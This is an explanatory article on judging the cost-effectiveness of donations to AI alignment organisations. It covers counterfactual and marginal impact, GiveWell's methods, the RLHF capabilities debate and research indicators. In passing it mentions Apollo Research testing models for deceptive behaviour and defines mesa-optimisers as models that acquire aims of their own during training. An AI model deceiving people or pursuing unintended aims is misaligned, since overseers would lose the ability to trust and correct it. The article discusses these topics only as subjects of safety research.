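# How to judge the cost-effectiveness of donations to AI alignment organisations when their impact is hard to measure

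## What does cost-effectiveness mean for a donation to AI alignment?

AI alignment aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Nonprofits that depend on donations do much of this work, and donors choosing between them want to know which does the most good with the money. The usual measure is cost-effectiveness, which is the good a donation causes divided by its cost. An alignment organisation's accounts show the cost, but the good would be a lower risk of harm from AI, which donors cannot observe directly.

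In *hollowing's Shortform* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, hollowing asked which alignment organisations were the most cost-effective to give to. Hollowing was new to the subject and wanted to give most of a large inheritance to alignment groups. Another user replied that cost is easy to measure, but that they knew of no alignment organisation whose mission allowed anyone to measure its effect. They advised hollowing to work out what drew them to the subject and which signs would show that some organisations were making progress. They recommended picking another cause if no organisation had a visible impact, but considered it "cost-effective enough" if some had an impact that convinced the donor, even without many numbers.

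This last claim lets a donor act, but it is less precise than it seems. "Enough" implies a threshold, which helps someone who is deciding whether to give to alignment at all. Someone who has already decided to give, and now has to divide a sum between a dozen organisations, needs to rank them. A donor can be quite sure that an organisation has an effect and still have no idea how large it is, or how much the next gift would add.

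### The organisations that seek donations

Researchers define alignment in several ways, some of them incompatible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common definition requires an AI's goals, values and behaviours to match what its creators or operators intend. Scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most current research deals only with behaviour and defines alignment more simply as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Many organisations prefer the broader term "AI safety", which also covers people's misuse of AI.

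The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 technical organisations with about 645 full-time staff, and 45 policy, governance and advocacy organisations with about 489. These figures are rough, because the analyst used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. One commenter objected that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The lists also include companies such as Anthropic and public bodies such as the European AI Office, which do not depend on donations.

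Those that do are, broadly, research groups, training programmes, and communication and policy groups. Redwood Research and METR, which tests what AI models can do, are research groups. MATS, a training programme, places newcomers with experienced mentors. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy, while ControlAI campaigns for it. Funders often use "capacity-building" to cover training, events, media, shared offices and career advice, as the *AI safety funder bulletin* does.

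A single organisation may do several of these things. The Center for AI Safety's *Help us mitigate AI risks* asks for donations to fund research, enlarge the field and advise governments. FAR.AI, a research group, makes a similar appeal in *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*. Some organisations, including Redwood Research and GovAI, accept donations online but do not publicly seek them, according to a table in *GiveWell for AI safety*.

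### Average and marginal, gross and counterfactual

Cost is easier to measure than impact, though harder than the reply on LessWrong suggests. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field for MATS describes the difficulty of deciding which spending counts. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, covers biosecurity, climate and global health as well as AI, which accounts for an estimated 10 to 25 per cent of its funding and effort. The cost of a donation to its general budget is the full sum, but only a fraction of that pays for AI safety work.

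A nonprofit can also recover some of the money it spends. Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research, moved most of its staff into a new company, Elicit, in 2023. Commenting on the notes, Austin Chen put Ought's lifetime spending at about $10 million and the cash it later received for its Elicit shares at $8 million, which its board can spend on the mission again. On those figures, the cost of whatever good Ought did was $10 million, or $2 million if the recovered cash is subtracted.

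The good that a donation causes can cost much more than a charity's average figures suggest. Suppose a training programme spends $1 million a year and produces 20 safety researchers, at an average of $50,000 each. It has already taken its best applicants and filled its office, so another $200,000 would pay for only two more places, at $100,000 each. If one of those two trainees would have become a safety researcher anyway, the donor has paid $200,000 for one additional researcher, four times the programme's average.

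A marginal donation is the next sum an organisation receives, as distinct from the average of all it has spent. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it. Both ideas fit into one expression. Write B(x) for the amount of good in the world when the organisation has a budget of x. Then:

- average value of its money = [B(x) − B(0)] / x
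- value of a marginal donation d = [B(x + d) − B(x)] / d

Because B includes all the good in the world, the subtraction removes whatever would have happened without the donation. A donor who divides an organisation's total output by its total budget skips this subtraction and also gets an average over the whole budget, rather than the effect of their own donation.

The gap can be wide in practice. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, estimates in *Our impact* that the average pledger will donate $100,000 over the course of the pledge. It credits itself with about $15,000 of this, after discounting for time, the effectiveness of the charities chosen and what people would have given anyway. For 2025 it reports $16 million of additional donations at a cost of $2.3 million, or roughly $7 for each dollar spent, and warns that this is an average,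 not a marginal figure.

The counterfactual also includes what other donors do. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities, mostly in global health, and directs money to the best it finds, calls it "funging" when one gift displaces another. On its page about impact estimates, GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) gives the example of a donor who gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, malaria nets, so the real effect of the gift is $50 worth of nets. Similarly, if a gift to an alignment organisation leads a large foundation to give that much less, the real effect of the gift is whatever the foundation does with the money it saved.

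Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation could use well before the value of each further dollar falls sharply. GiveWell distinguishes what an additional donation results in from how the charity officially uses the gift. Earmarking a donation rarely determines what it results in. If a donor reserves $10,000 for research at an organisation that also does advocacy, the managers can move $10,000 of unrestricted money from research to advocacy, leaving the research budget unchanged. GiveWell's method in an early post, *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*, is to gain confidence in the organisation as a whole, check its finances for warning signs and ask what it would do with more money. A donor to AI alignment can do all of this without measuring any effect on AI risk.

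Large funders apply the same reasoning to whole causes. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, describes moving money between its funds until the last dollar in each does about the same expected good. Within AI safety, people disagree about where an extra dollar would now do the most good. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that research charities have plenty of money and political advocacy groups too little, so donors should switch to advocacy even though they lose their tax deduction. If a donor can deduct gifts at a rate of 30 per cent, giving $100 to a research charity costs them $70, so an advocacy group has to do about 1.4 times as much good per dollar received to be equally cost-effective.

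### From money to lower risk

Between the gift and the good lies a chain. Money pays for an activity, the activity yields an output, the output may bring about an intermediate outcome in the world, and this in turn may lower the risk from AI. The links differ with the kind of organisation:

| Kind of organisation | Activity | Output | Intermediate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | Testing a method for detecting unsafe behaviour in AI models | A paper or a software tool | AI companies adopt the method |
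| Training programme | Mentoring new researchers | Graduates | Graduates do useful safety research that nobody would otherwise have done |
| Communication group | Making videos about AI risk | Minutes watched | Viewers change their careers, their votes or their giving |
| Policy group | Drafting rules and briefing officials | Reports and meetings | A government passes and enforces a better rule |

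An organisation's theory of change is its account of this chain, the steps by which its work should lower the risk from AI. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a short example. Forethought, a research nonprofit, wants to spend part of the extra money on fellowships and events to build up research and policy fields around its ideas. The growth of these fields is meant to ensure that the ideas change how companies develop AI. Most of the uncertainty is in this last step, over which Forethought has the least control.

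A donor can put rough odds on such steps. According to Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, some of the foundation's calculations start from a grantee's track record, while others start from its theory of change and the staff's view of how likely it is to succeed. Staff often run a calculation with optimistic and pessimistic inputs to see how much the answer changes. Each additional uncertain step lowers the odds that the whole plan succeeds. If three steps must all succeed after the output, and each has an even chance once the one before has worked, the plan has a one in eight chance of success.

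An indicator, or proxy, is something countable that stands in for the effect no one can observe. Papers, graduates and viewer-minutes are indicators near the start of the chain from donation to effect. An AI company's adoption of a method comes later and is more informative to a donor, but it happens less often and is harder to trace back to one organisation.

An early indicator can mislead badly even when everything in the chain goes to plan. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives two costs for each charity, one per output and one per life saved. A malaria net costs about $6 and an infant vaccination about $146, so nets look 24 times cheaper. Per life saved, however, nets cost an average of $5,500 and the vaccination programme $4,500. A donor who knew only the cost per item would rank the two the wrong way round. Any comparison between the cost of a paper and the cost of a graduate could mislead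 in the same way.

### How GiveWell estimates a cost per outcome

GiveWell can correct the ranking because it has evidence for the later links, and this is the standard that many donors have in mind when they ask about cost-effectiveness. In a worked example, GiveWell (2024) follows $3,000 through a programme that gives children in Nigeria preventive malaria medicine:

1. Delivering one monthly course costs about $1.37, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
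2. A child needs 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season. The money therefore covers 498 children.
3. Without the medicine, about 4.1 children in this population would die of malaria in a year. The count includes older children who do not take it but catch less malaria because the younger ones do.
4. Some 70 per cent of malaria deaths fall in the season, which leaves 2.9.
5. Academic studies of the medicine lead GiveWell to expect 46 per cent fewer deaths, or 1.3 lives saved.
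6. Other funders will shift some of their money elsewhere in response to the gift. GiveWell lowers the figure to 1.0.

The final step applies the counterfactual correction again, this time for the behaviour of other donors, and reduces the effect by almost a quarter.

The evidence behind such steps varies in quality. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) starts from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of randomised trials, in which handing out nets cut malaria cases by 45 per cent. GiveWell then adjusts for changes since the trials. For instance, mosquitoes have become more resistant to the insecticide, which makes the nets roughly 5 to 30 per cent less effective, depending on the place and the type of net. For Uganda, the estimate rises from about $3,400 to about $5,000 per death averted over the course of the calculation, largely because GiveWell subtracts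 32 per cent for money that other funders would otherwise have spent on nets.

Several of the inputs are much less reliable than the trials. GiveWell assumes that people use 63 per cent of the nets they receive and had not checked this against recent independent surveys. Its staff set the ranges of uncertainty by subjective judgement. GiveWell was also unsure how many children die of malaria in Uganda. Across the plausible range for that one number, the programme is between 8 and 21 times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people, GiveWell's benchmark. Some inputs have no true value. To compare treating clubfoot, a deformity that makes walking difficult, with programmes that save lives, the staff had to decide how bad clubfoot is relative to a child's death. They spoke to a disability expert and read the related literature, but GiveWell's *How we work, #3* (2023) concedes that the question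 has no correct numerical answer.

GiveWell rounds its costs per life saved up to the nearest $500. It does not expect its estimates to be literally true and uses them mainly to compare programmes (*How we work, #1*, 2023). It can also approve a grant that falls slightly below its threshold if there are strong qualitative points in its favour, such as a good track record. For a small portion of its grants, including one for research into the wider effects of cash transfers, GiveWell relies on qualitative reasoning without substantial modelling. In these cases, the staff member in charge believed that the expected impact justified the cost, and may have done no formal analysis. This is close to the advice on LessWrong, but GiveWell's staff have also modelled many other grants and can check their judgements against a benchmark and a threshold, and nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI safety.

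## Why is the effect of alignment work so hard to measure?

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. He wanted to know, for example, how much giving $10 million to a particular organisation would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI by 2035, and would have accepted a range as wide as 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said that even a very rough estimate would require inventing numbers for highly uncertain inputs. Readers would disagree about those numbers, and changing them would radically change the result.

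### An outcome that happens once or not at all

GiveWell knows roughly what malaria nets achieve because malaria kills many children every year, so researchers can compare deaths in places with and without nets. Human extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to learn from it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff contrast work on AI risk with the environmental movement, which can track water quality, wildlife diversity and carbon dioxide emissions. They add that even if no catastrophe ever occurs, it will be difficult to say which projects prevented it, or whether any did.

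Suppose a grant lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, which would be an enormous achievement. History would turn out the same with or without the grant in 999 cases out of 1,000. To detect the difference by common statistical standards, a randomised trial would need about 1.4 million worlds with the grant and as many without it.

If people survived an AI catastrophe, they would know that the grants as a whole had not been enough, but not which ones had helped, and the money would already have been spent. The success of many grants also depends on how AI companies and governments behave once the danger is much greater than it is now, so even intermediate results may be years away. Until then, grantmakers get little feedback on their choices.

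### Credit that several groups share

Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, includes the founder's account of how Apollo began. A personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him start research without worrying about his finances. The training programme MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and find colleagues, and he believes "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". His mentor and others encouraged him to try, and philanthropists supplied the starting capital.

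If each of these was indispensable, each can claim all of Apollo as its counterfactual impact. Suppose four funders spent $250,000 each. Each can truthfully report that it brought about Apollo for $250,000, even though Apollo cost them $1 million in total.

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher, Alice, working on the same problem as ten other teams. Someone else would probably find her results anyway, so the counterfactual impact of funding her may be close to zero. The same is true of each of the other teams, even though together they solve the problem. Because counterfactual impacts can add up to much more or much less than the total, a donor cannot check an organisation's claim by seeing whether everyone's claims sum to it.

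The evidence for such claims is also weak. It consists largely of what people remember about their own careers, and the post's author admits to partly cherry-picking the testimonials.

### A few cases that account for most of the value

The same post reports a 2023 survey in which 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, named the four main influences on their careers. University groups came up 82 times and the careers service 80,000 Hours 66 times. MATS, still new in the years the survey mainly covers, came up six times. Such a tally counts the founder of an important organisation the same as anyone else. If Apollo turns out to matter a great deal, one participant could account for most of what MATS achieved in his year.

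The value of alignment projects may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few projects account for most of the total. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform where charitable projects raise money, replied to Trazzi that AI safety resembles early-stage venture funding, where investors speculate on unproven teams and ideas. Venture investors typically make most of their profit from a few companies. Nobody has measured the value of enough alignment projects to show that they follow the same pattern, but if they do, an organisation's record can be very misleading.

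If one in 100 of an organisation's projects is worth 1,000 units of good and the rest are worth 1 each, the average is about 11. A donor who examines ten of its past projects has a 90 per cent chance of finding no big success, and would then estimate the average at 1. One big success among the ten would raise the estimate to about 101, so no sample of ten projects can give an estimate close to 11.

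Comparisons between organisations are also unreliable. Suppose a second organisation has big successes half as often as the first, which makes its average project worth a little over half as much. If a donor examines ten projects from each, there is an 86 per cent chance that neither sample contains a big success and the two organisations look identical.

More data would help, but it often doesn't exist. According to Campos and Schiff, some approaches that the field considers promising have no more than a few dozen people working on them. If funders give such an approach too little money at the start, they may never find out whether it was any good.

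### Work that may do harm

Alignment research can increase the risk it is meant to reduce, whereas a malaria net is very unlikely to increase malaria. The research can make AI systems more capable or more profitable, and so lead to dangerous systems being built sooner. People in the field call this a capabilities externality.

The best-known dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argues that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems. He also thinks other techniques worked nearly as well and other people would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF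 and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent over those years, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, disagreed. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its conversational format and easy access, which showed the public how far AI had already come. He also objected that if every influence on AI investment were credited this much, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation. A later comment corrected the arithmetic. The variances have to add up rather than the effects, so a hundred independent influences that each shift investment by $10 billion produce a standard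 deviation of only $100 billion.

Later in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion in extra investment was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka still thought the $10 billion would speed up AI development three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

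In this exchange, rough numbers helped two people who seemed far apart find that they disagreed much less than they had thought about how much harm RLHF did. But neither estimated its benefits in weeks or dollars, so it remained unclear whether its overall effect was good or bad. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects one of Christiano's premises. Conjecture argues that it is dangerous to excuse work on capabilities on the grounds that others would soon do the same, and that the downsides are much larger than they appear.

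Grants raise the same problem. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that critics blame the grant for helping OpenAI to accelerate AI. Its defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little later, while the grant may have given the foundation some influence over safety. If the defenders are right about the fundraising, the money itself did little harm and little good, and the case for the grant depends on how much influence the foundation gained.

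An organisation can know what it spends and how many people it reaches without knowing whether its work helps. Lightcone used to run shared offices for people working on AI risks. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* puts the costs at $70,000 a month for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink, about $5,000 for contractors and perhaps $75,000 a year in staff time. Some 500 to 600 people used the offices. According to Campos and Schiff, Lightcone closed them because of serious concerns about whether their impact had been positive or negative.

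Test scores may also fail to show whether alignment work helped or did harm. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They compared this score with the models' results on safety tests. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers had used to test alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 per cent. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 per cent on average. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" score simply by training a larger model, so a donor cannot take a better score on such a test as evidence of safer AI. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation would not make a benchmark good, and a high one does not prove that a particular piece of research did harm.

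### Results that go out of date

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, told Trazzi that, in her personal view, one obstacle was speed. As she understood it, a study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. ChatGPT was less than three years old when she wrote. An eight-year study of an alignment programme that began the day ChatGPT came out would produce results in late 2030, and they would partly describe how the programme worked in 2022.

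Zabel's other examples concern the work itself. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, can come into fashion and go out within a few years. An organisation that works with one political party may lose much of its expected value after an election. Campos and Schiff note that a single breakthrough could make a research direction or policy proposal obsolete, which makes it harder for donors to commit money long-term.

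Coefficient Giving's survey shows how quickly evidence ages. It mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cautions against treating it as up to date. Before 2023, many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, but newcomers now more often encounter it directly.

### How the value of a grant depends on worldview

A worldview here is a set of linked assumptions about AI, such as when it will become dangerous and what could help. The post *GiveWell for AI safety*, which took about 20 hours of work, shows how such assumptions can reverse a ranking. It distinguishes between "guarding" organisations, which develop checks through testing or policy so that companies build and release AI models only when it is safe, and "robustness" organisations, which develop techniques to make the models safe.

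The post lists SaferAI under guarding. SaferAI looks like an excellent place to give to a donor who believes that checks can reliably push AI companies to do the technical work themselves, and that outsiders would achieve little by attempting it. It looks much worse to someone who expects the checks to fail against more advanced models or to collapse when the political mood changes. The two donors can rank SaferAI at opposite ends of their lists even if they agree about everything it has done so far.

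Some invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose that, for each dollar, a guarding organisation does 10 units of good if checks work and 1 if they do not. A robustness organisation does 2 units if checks work and 6 if they do not. If p is the probability that checks work, the guarding organisation is the better choice when

10p + 1(1 − p) > 2p + 6(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 38 per cent. A donor at 30 per cent should choose robustness and a donor at 50 per cent should choose guarding. More information about either organisation's output would do little to settle which of them is right about p.

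Views about how difficult alignment is can even change whether the estimated effect of the work is positive or negative. Christiano concedes that if his whole approach to alignment is impractical, most of the benefits of RLHF are not real, while any acceleration of AI remains. Campos and Schiff describe a similar split in the field. One camp wants to improve language models until they can automate safety research, and looks more favourably on the AI companies' own safety strategies. Another thinks this will fail or backfire, and wants governments to enforce a pause.

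Indicators are not neutral, because funders choose them according to their views about which developments raise or lower the risk. Some published guides leave this judgement to the reader. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) describes organisations that Zvi believes do good work, so that donors can find ones that fit the causes and methods they already favour. *GiveWell for AI safety* sorts the field by theory of change but leaves the ranking of six organisations seeking donations uncertain.

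### Whether rough numbers are worth having

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Trazzi that any estimate that ignored these fundamental disagreements was "pretty doomed". He thought it might make sense to state a worldview first and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if it were true. In the invented example, an analyst would publish the figures 10, 1, 2 and 6 and let donors supply their own p. Donors could then see which assumption decided the result, though they would still have to decide which worldview to hold.

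Dickens made the strongest case for estimates in the discussion, despite his doubts about their accuracy. He thinks rough numbers are underrated and that people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. He shared a model, with what he called "extremely made-up inputs", that compared conventional animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark concerned with AI and harm to animals. Because he had shared it, someone involved with the benchmark was able to correct him within about two hours, replying that the benchmark had cost roughly a tenth of what he had assumed.

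Several of the barriers people listed have little to do with whether anyone can estimate the effect. Zabel suspected that few small and medium-sized donors would respond to published estimates. Chen thought that few people had the skill to make them, and that it took a thick skin to criticise colleagues in a close-knit field where opinions travel by word of mouth. He added that Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had little incentive to publish their analyses, because they would be funded anyway and publication could only expose them to criticism. A user called aog, replying on Longview's behalf, agreed with the others about why AI safety had no GiveWell, but said that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising people who want to give more than $100,000 a year. The lack of public estimates is therefore poor evidence that professionals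 find them useless.

Little had changed by April 2026. Chen reported that he and a colleague had published one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and that Manifund had no others planned. That month, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of funding opportunities in AI safety, with a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks compares it partly to GiveWell, but it relies on experienced reviewers who publish their favourite projects and explain their choices. He acknowledges that it could turn into a popularity contest. Such a database would provide donors with useful informed opinions, but it would not by itself provide estimates of how much good a project does.

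Even when impact is hard to measure, a rough estimate can be worth making if the options differ greatly in cost-effectiveness. Suppose that a donor's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If one organisation is 100 times as cost-effective as another, the donor will still rank the two correctly about 92 per cent of the time. If it is only twice as cost-effective, the figure falls to about 58 per cent, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. (The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) Where the differences are small, a donor should spend little time on the calculation and give little weight to the resulting ranking.

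Asking a narrower question also helps. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) considers what would happen if each of 18 funding proposals received none, part or all of the money. For ControlAI, the outcome is whether sitting members of parliament sign a public campaign statement, which anyone can check. The exercise leaves out projects without a suitable outcome of this kind, including a podcast and a shared workspace. Even where signatures can be counted, they don't show that risk has fallen.

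Uncertainty about AI safety as a cause is different from uncertainty about which organisation to support. Trazzi also wanted comparisons with GiveWell's charities. Zabel warned that these depend on population ethics (how to value lives that may or may not come to exist), the number of beings in the far future and other contested philosophical questions. These questions matter greatly when choosing between alignment and malaria, but much less when choosing between two groups that both try to prevent the same catastrophe, because most of the uncertainty affects both groups equally. The uncertainties that matter for that choice are those that affect the groups differently, such as whether outside checks can restrain AI companies, or whether a line of research speeds up capabilities.

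## Which indicators can a donor use for a research organisation?

Research organisations leave more public evidence than most charities. As indicators, a donor can use their published papers, whether other researchers cite or build on those papers, whether AI companies adopt their methods, the track records of their staff, and experts' opinions of their work.

### Papers, citations and peer review

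The simplest indicator is papers per dollar. A donor can count papers on an organisation's website or on Google Scholar. Most US nonprofits report their spending in a public tax return, Form 990, which usually appears a year or more late. The ratio shows whether an organisation produces anything, but it counts a trivial paper the same as an important one. A group that spends $2 million on ten papers looks two and a half times as productive as a group that produces four for the same money, even if one of those four leads AI companies to test for a danger they had missed. A group can also raise its count without doing more research, by splitting one result into several papers or choosing projects it can finish quickly.

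Citation counts partly reflect a paper's importance. In *Shallow review of cost-effectivness of technical AI safety orgs*, Kniejski planned to collect papers from organisations' websites, citation counts from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and funding figures from several funders' grant databases, then compare organisations with similar theories of change. He argued that citations were a good proxy because they are easy to count and reflect how much other people have engaged with a paper.

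Kniejski asked for between $500 and $3,000 on Manifund. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, offered part of the money because he wanted more public analysis of this kind, but he expected the project to be hard. Austin Chen doubted that cost-effectiveness was a good measure for technical research, and suggested trying the method on one organisation in public before collecting all the data. Kniejski conceded that, at worst, he would be measuring how well organisations communicate their findings. He dropped the plan about two months later. After reading more of the literature, he had concluded that nobody knows what to do about technical research, though he thought governance and field-building might be different.

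Citations also take years to accumulate, so they are of little use for judging a new organisation. The count depends on the size of the audience too. A technique that makes AI models more useful interests far more researchers than one that only makes them safer, so a high count may partly reflect a contribution to capabilities. Researchers can inflate their counts by citing themselves or by writing survey articles, which attract citations easily. It is fairer to compare papers of the same age on the same topic.

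Acceptance by a peer-reviewed conference or journal shows that a few specialists found the work competent and new. Donors can check it in published proceedings. But reviewers do not usually ask whether a paper lowers the risk from AI, and much alignment research appears only as blog posts. An organisation can also improve its acceptance rate by submitting to easier venues or choosing topics that reviewers already like.

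Peer review can even hide what a paper is for. In 2021, Michael Cohen and two colleagues published a method for making an AI system imitate a person safely. They explained in a blog post that the work was about mesa-optimisers, models that acquire aims of their own during training, but the paper did not contain the term. An analyst known as Larks wondered whether the reviewers were the reason for the omission.

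### Larks's annual reviews

Larks found the paper while reviewing almost the whole field, which he did every year from 2016 to 2021. He compared each organisation's output with its budget, and likened his role to that of GiveWell or an analyst who assesses shares for investors.

For the 2021 review he gathered papers from December 2020 to November 2021 and listed joint papers under the first author's organisation, so that each counted once. He wrote short assessments of many of the papers, saying what they contributed and whether he was convinced. He also emailed the organisations to ask about their finances and staff changes, and sent many of them drafts to check. Then he weighed what each organisation had produced against what it had spent, using his judgement rather than a formula.

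Larks estimated how urgently an organisation needed money by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its budget for the next year. BERI, which supports research groups at universities, had about $2.4 million and planned to spend $2 million in 2022, so it had enough for 1.2 years. Larks was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. Unlike a count of papers, this ratio gives a donor some indication of an organisation's room for more funding.

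Larks acknowledged that his method gave a sense of average cost-effectiveness but could not show what a marginal donation would do. It also favoured older organisations, because new ones have no output to judge. He thought this preference was right for donors without inside knowledge, and that people who knew the founders should fund the early years. He concentrated on papers partly because they were easier to measure, but also because he believed progress would come from persuading AI researchers. He expected campaigns aimed at the general public to do more harm than good. A donor who disagrees about public campaigns has little reason to mark advocacy groups down for their low profile in his reviews.

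Donors can't judge an organisation by its published research if it keeps most of its results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, decided to do this by default in 2018. It published almost nothing that year and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. Larks accepted that some results might be dangerous to publish, but argued that a group that had found nothing could give the same explanation, so donors who took it on trust would be easy to exploit. He suggested that large donors might read the private work and vouch for it to other donors, though he had no sign that MIRI was arranging this.

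Larks could miss even published work. One reader asked why two of his reviews in a row had left out infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning that MIRI had named among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that perhaps he should have included it.

Counting relevant publications is sometimes informative. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship supports PhD students, and Larks looked up what the 2018 and 2019 fellows had published. Judging by the abstracts, more than half had produced nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had contributed to a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told him that the fellowship was partly meant to build a community, but he found little evidence that the fellows worked together. The count did not prove that the fellowship had failed, but a donor could use it to ask a specific question about the fellowship's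 theory of change.

In 2021 Larks also asked organisations which group other than their own they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was the clear favourite. He warned that the question favoured well-known groups and that some respondents might hope for a grant from the fund, although he thought most were sincere.

He gave his own donation to the same fund. Although he had spent a year reading about research output, his choice depended largely on which organisations still needed money and disclosed enough for him to evaluate them. Many of the organisations whose research he rated most highly were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little. The fund paid individual safety researchers, which he considered extremely valuable. He published his decision in a simple cipher so that readers would make up their own minds first, and asked them not to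 treat it as a recommendation because he had conflicts of interest that he could not disclose.

The 2021 review was Larks's last. By then he was spending more time collecting information and less analysing it, and had thought of hiring an assistant. He later explained that the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful amount of work, and that he could not tell how many people they helped. They received many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. Chen offered to pay him for the past reviews or to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023.

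Nobody knows how much money the reviews influenced. Some donors told him that the reviews had been useful, occasionally years afterwards, but they generally could not say how much difference they had made. He eventually learned that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned one, but he knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. A LessWrong moderator praised the series as one of the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research, which suggests that many people used it to find papers rather than to choose charities.

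### Adoption and follow-up work

Adoption of an organisation's research is a more direct indicator of impact than the number of papers it publishes. If an AI developer trains its models with the organisation's safety method, or a government uses its test to decide what to allow, the research has changed how people handle real systems. AI companies publish reports on their new models, often called system cards, and some of these list outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Government institutes also publish evaluations and the software they use for them. A donor can search these sources for the organisation's name and ask it for a contact at the company who can confirm that its work was used.

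The useful evidence that an organisation's test had an impact is a decision that went differently because of it, such as a delayed release or an added safeguard. Companies often keep such decisions private, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence against an organisation. A mention in a system card does not show that the test changed anything, because the company may have released the model as planned or may otherwise have run a similar test itself. Companies also like to be seen working with independent experts, and a group that depends on their cooperation has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

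Adoption also doesn't show whether a method does good. AI developers widely adopted RLHF, but Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much harm it had done. Companies are quickest to adopt safety methods that also improve their products, and these methods are the most likely to speed up AI development.

Follow-up work by other researchers is easier to find than adoption. Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given paper, and a donor can read a handful to see whether they use its method or merely mention it. Ten papers that build on a technique are better evidence than a hundred that list it among related work. Follow-up work is also stronger evidence that a technique is valuable when it comes from a group unconnected to the people who developed it. In his last review, Larks wondered whether a way of interpreting the parts of image models would work for language models. A researcher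 replied that their team had released a first attempt the day before, and could make sense of some components of a language model, though not yet of individual neurons. The technique had spread to a new kind of model, but partly through people who had developed it.

A research community can also work for years on a question that does not matter. Groups that share funders and friends may keep extending one another's work, and their follow-up papers will look the same to a donor as those in a productive field.

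### How well experts predict good research

A donor who can't judge an organisation's papers can ask someone qualified to do so. The evidence on how far to trust that person's judgement is much better in medical research than in alignment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has panels of scientists score research proposals, and generally funds the best-scoring ones first.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared the score each grant received from its review panel, a percentile rank where 0 is best, with the papers the grant produced within five years and the citations to those papers up to 2013. Among grants from the same field and year, those with scores about 10 points worse had 19.6 per cent fewer citations. Allowing for the applicant's publication record reduced the gap to 15.2 per cent, and allowing for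 experience, earlier grants and institution hardly changed it further. The panels had therefore learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs.

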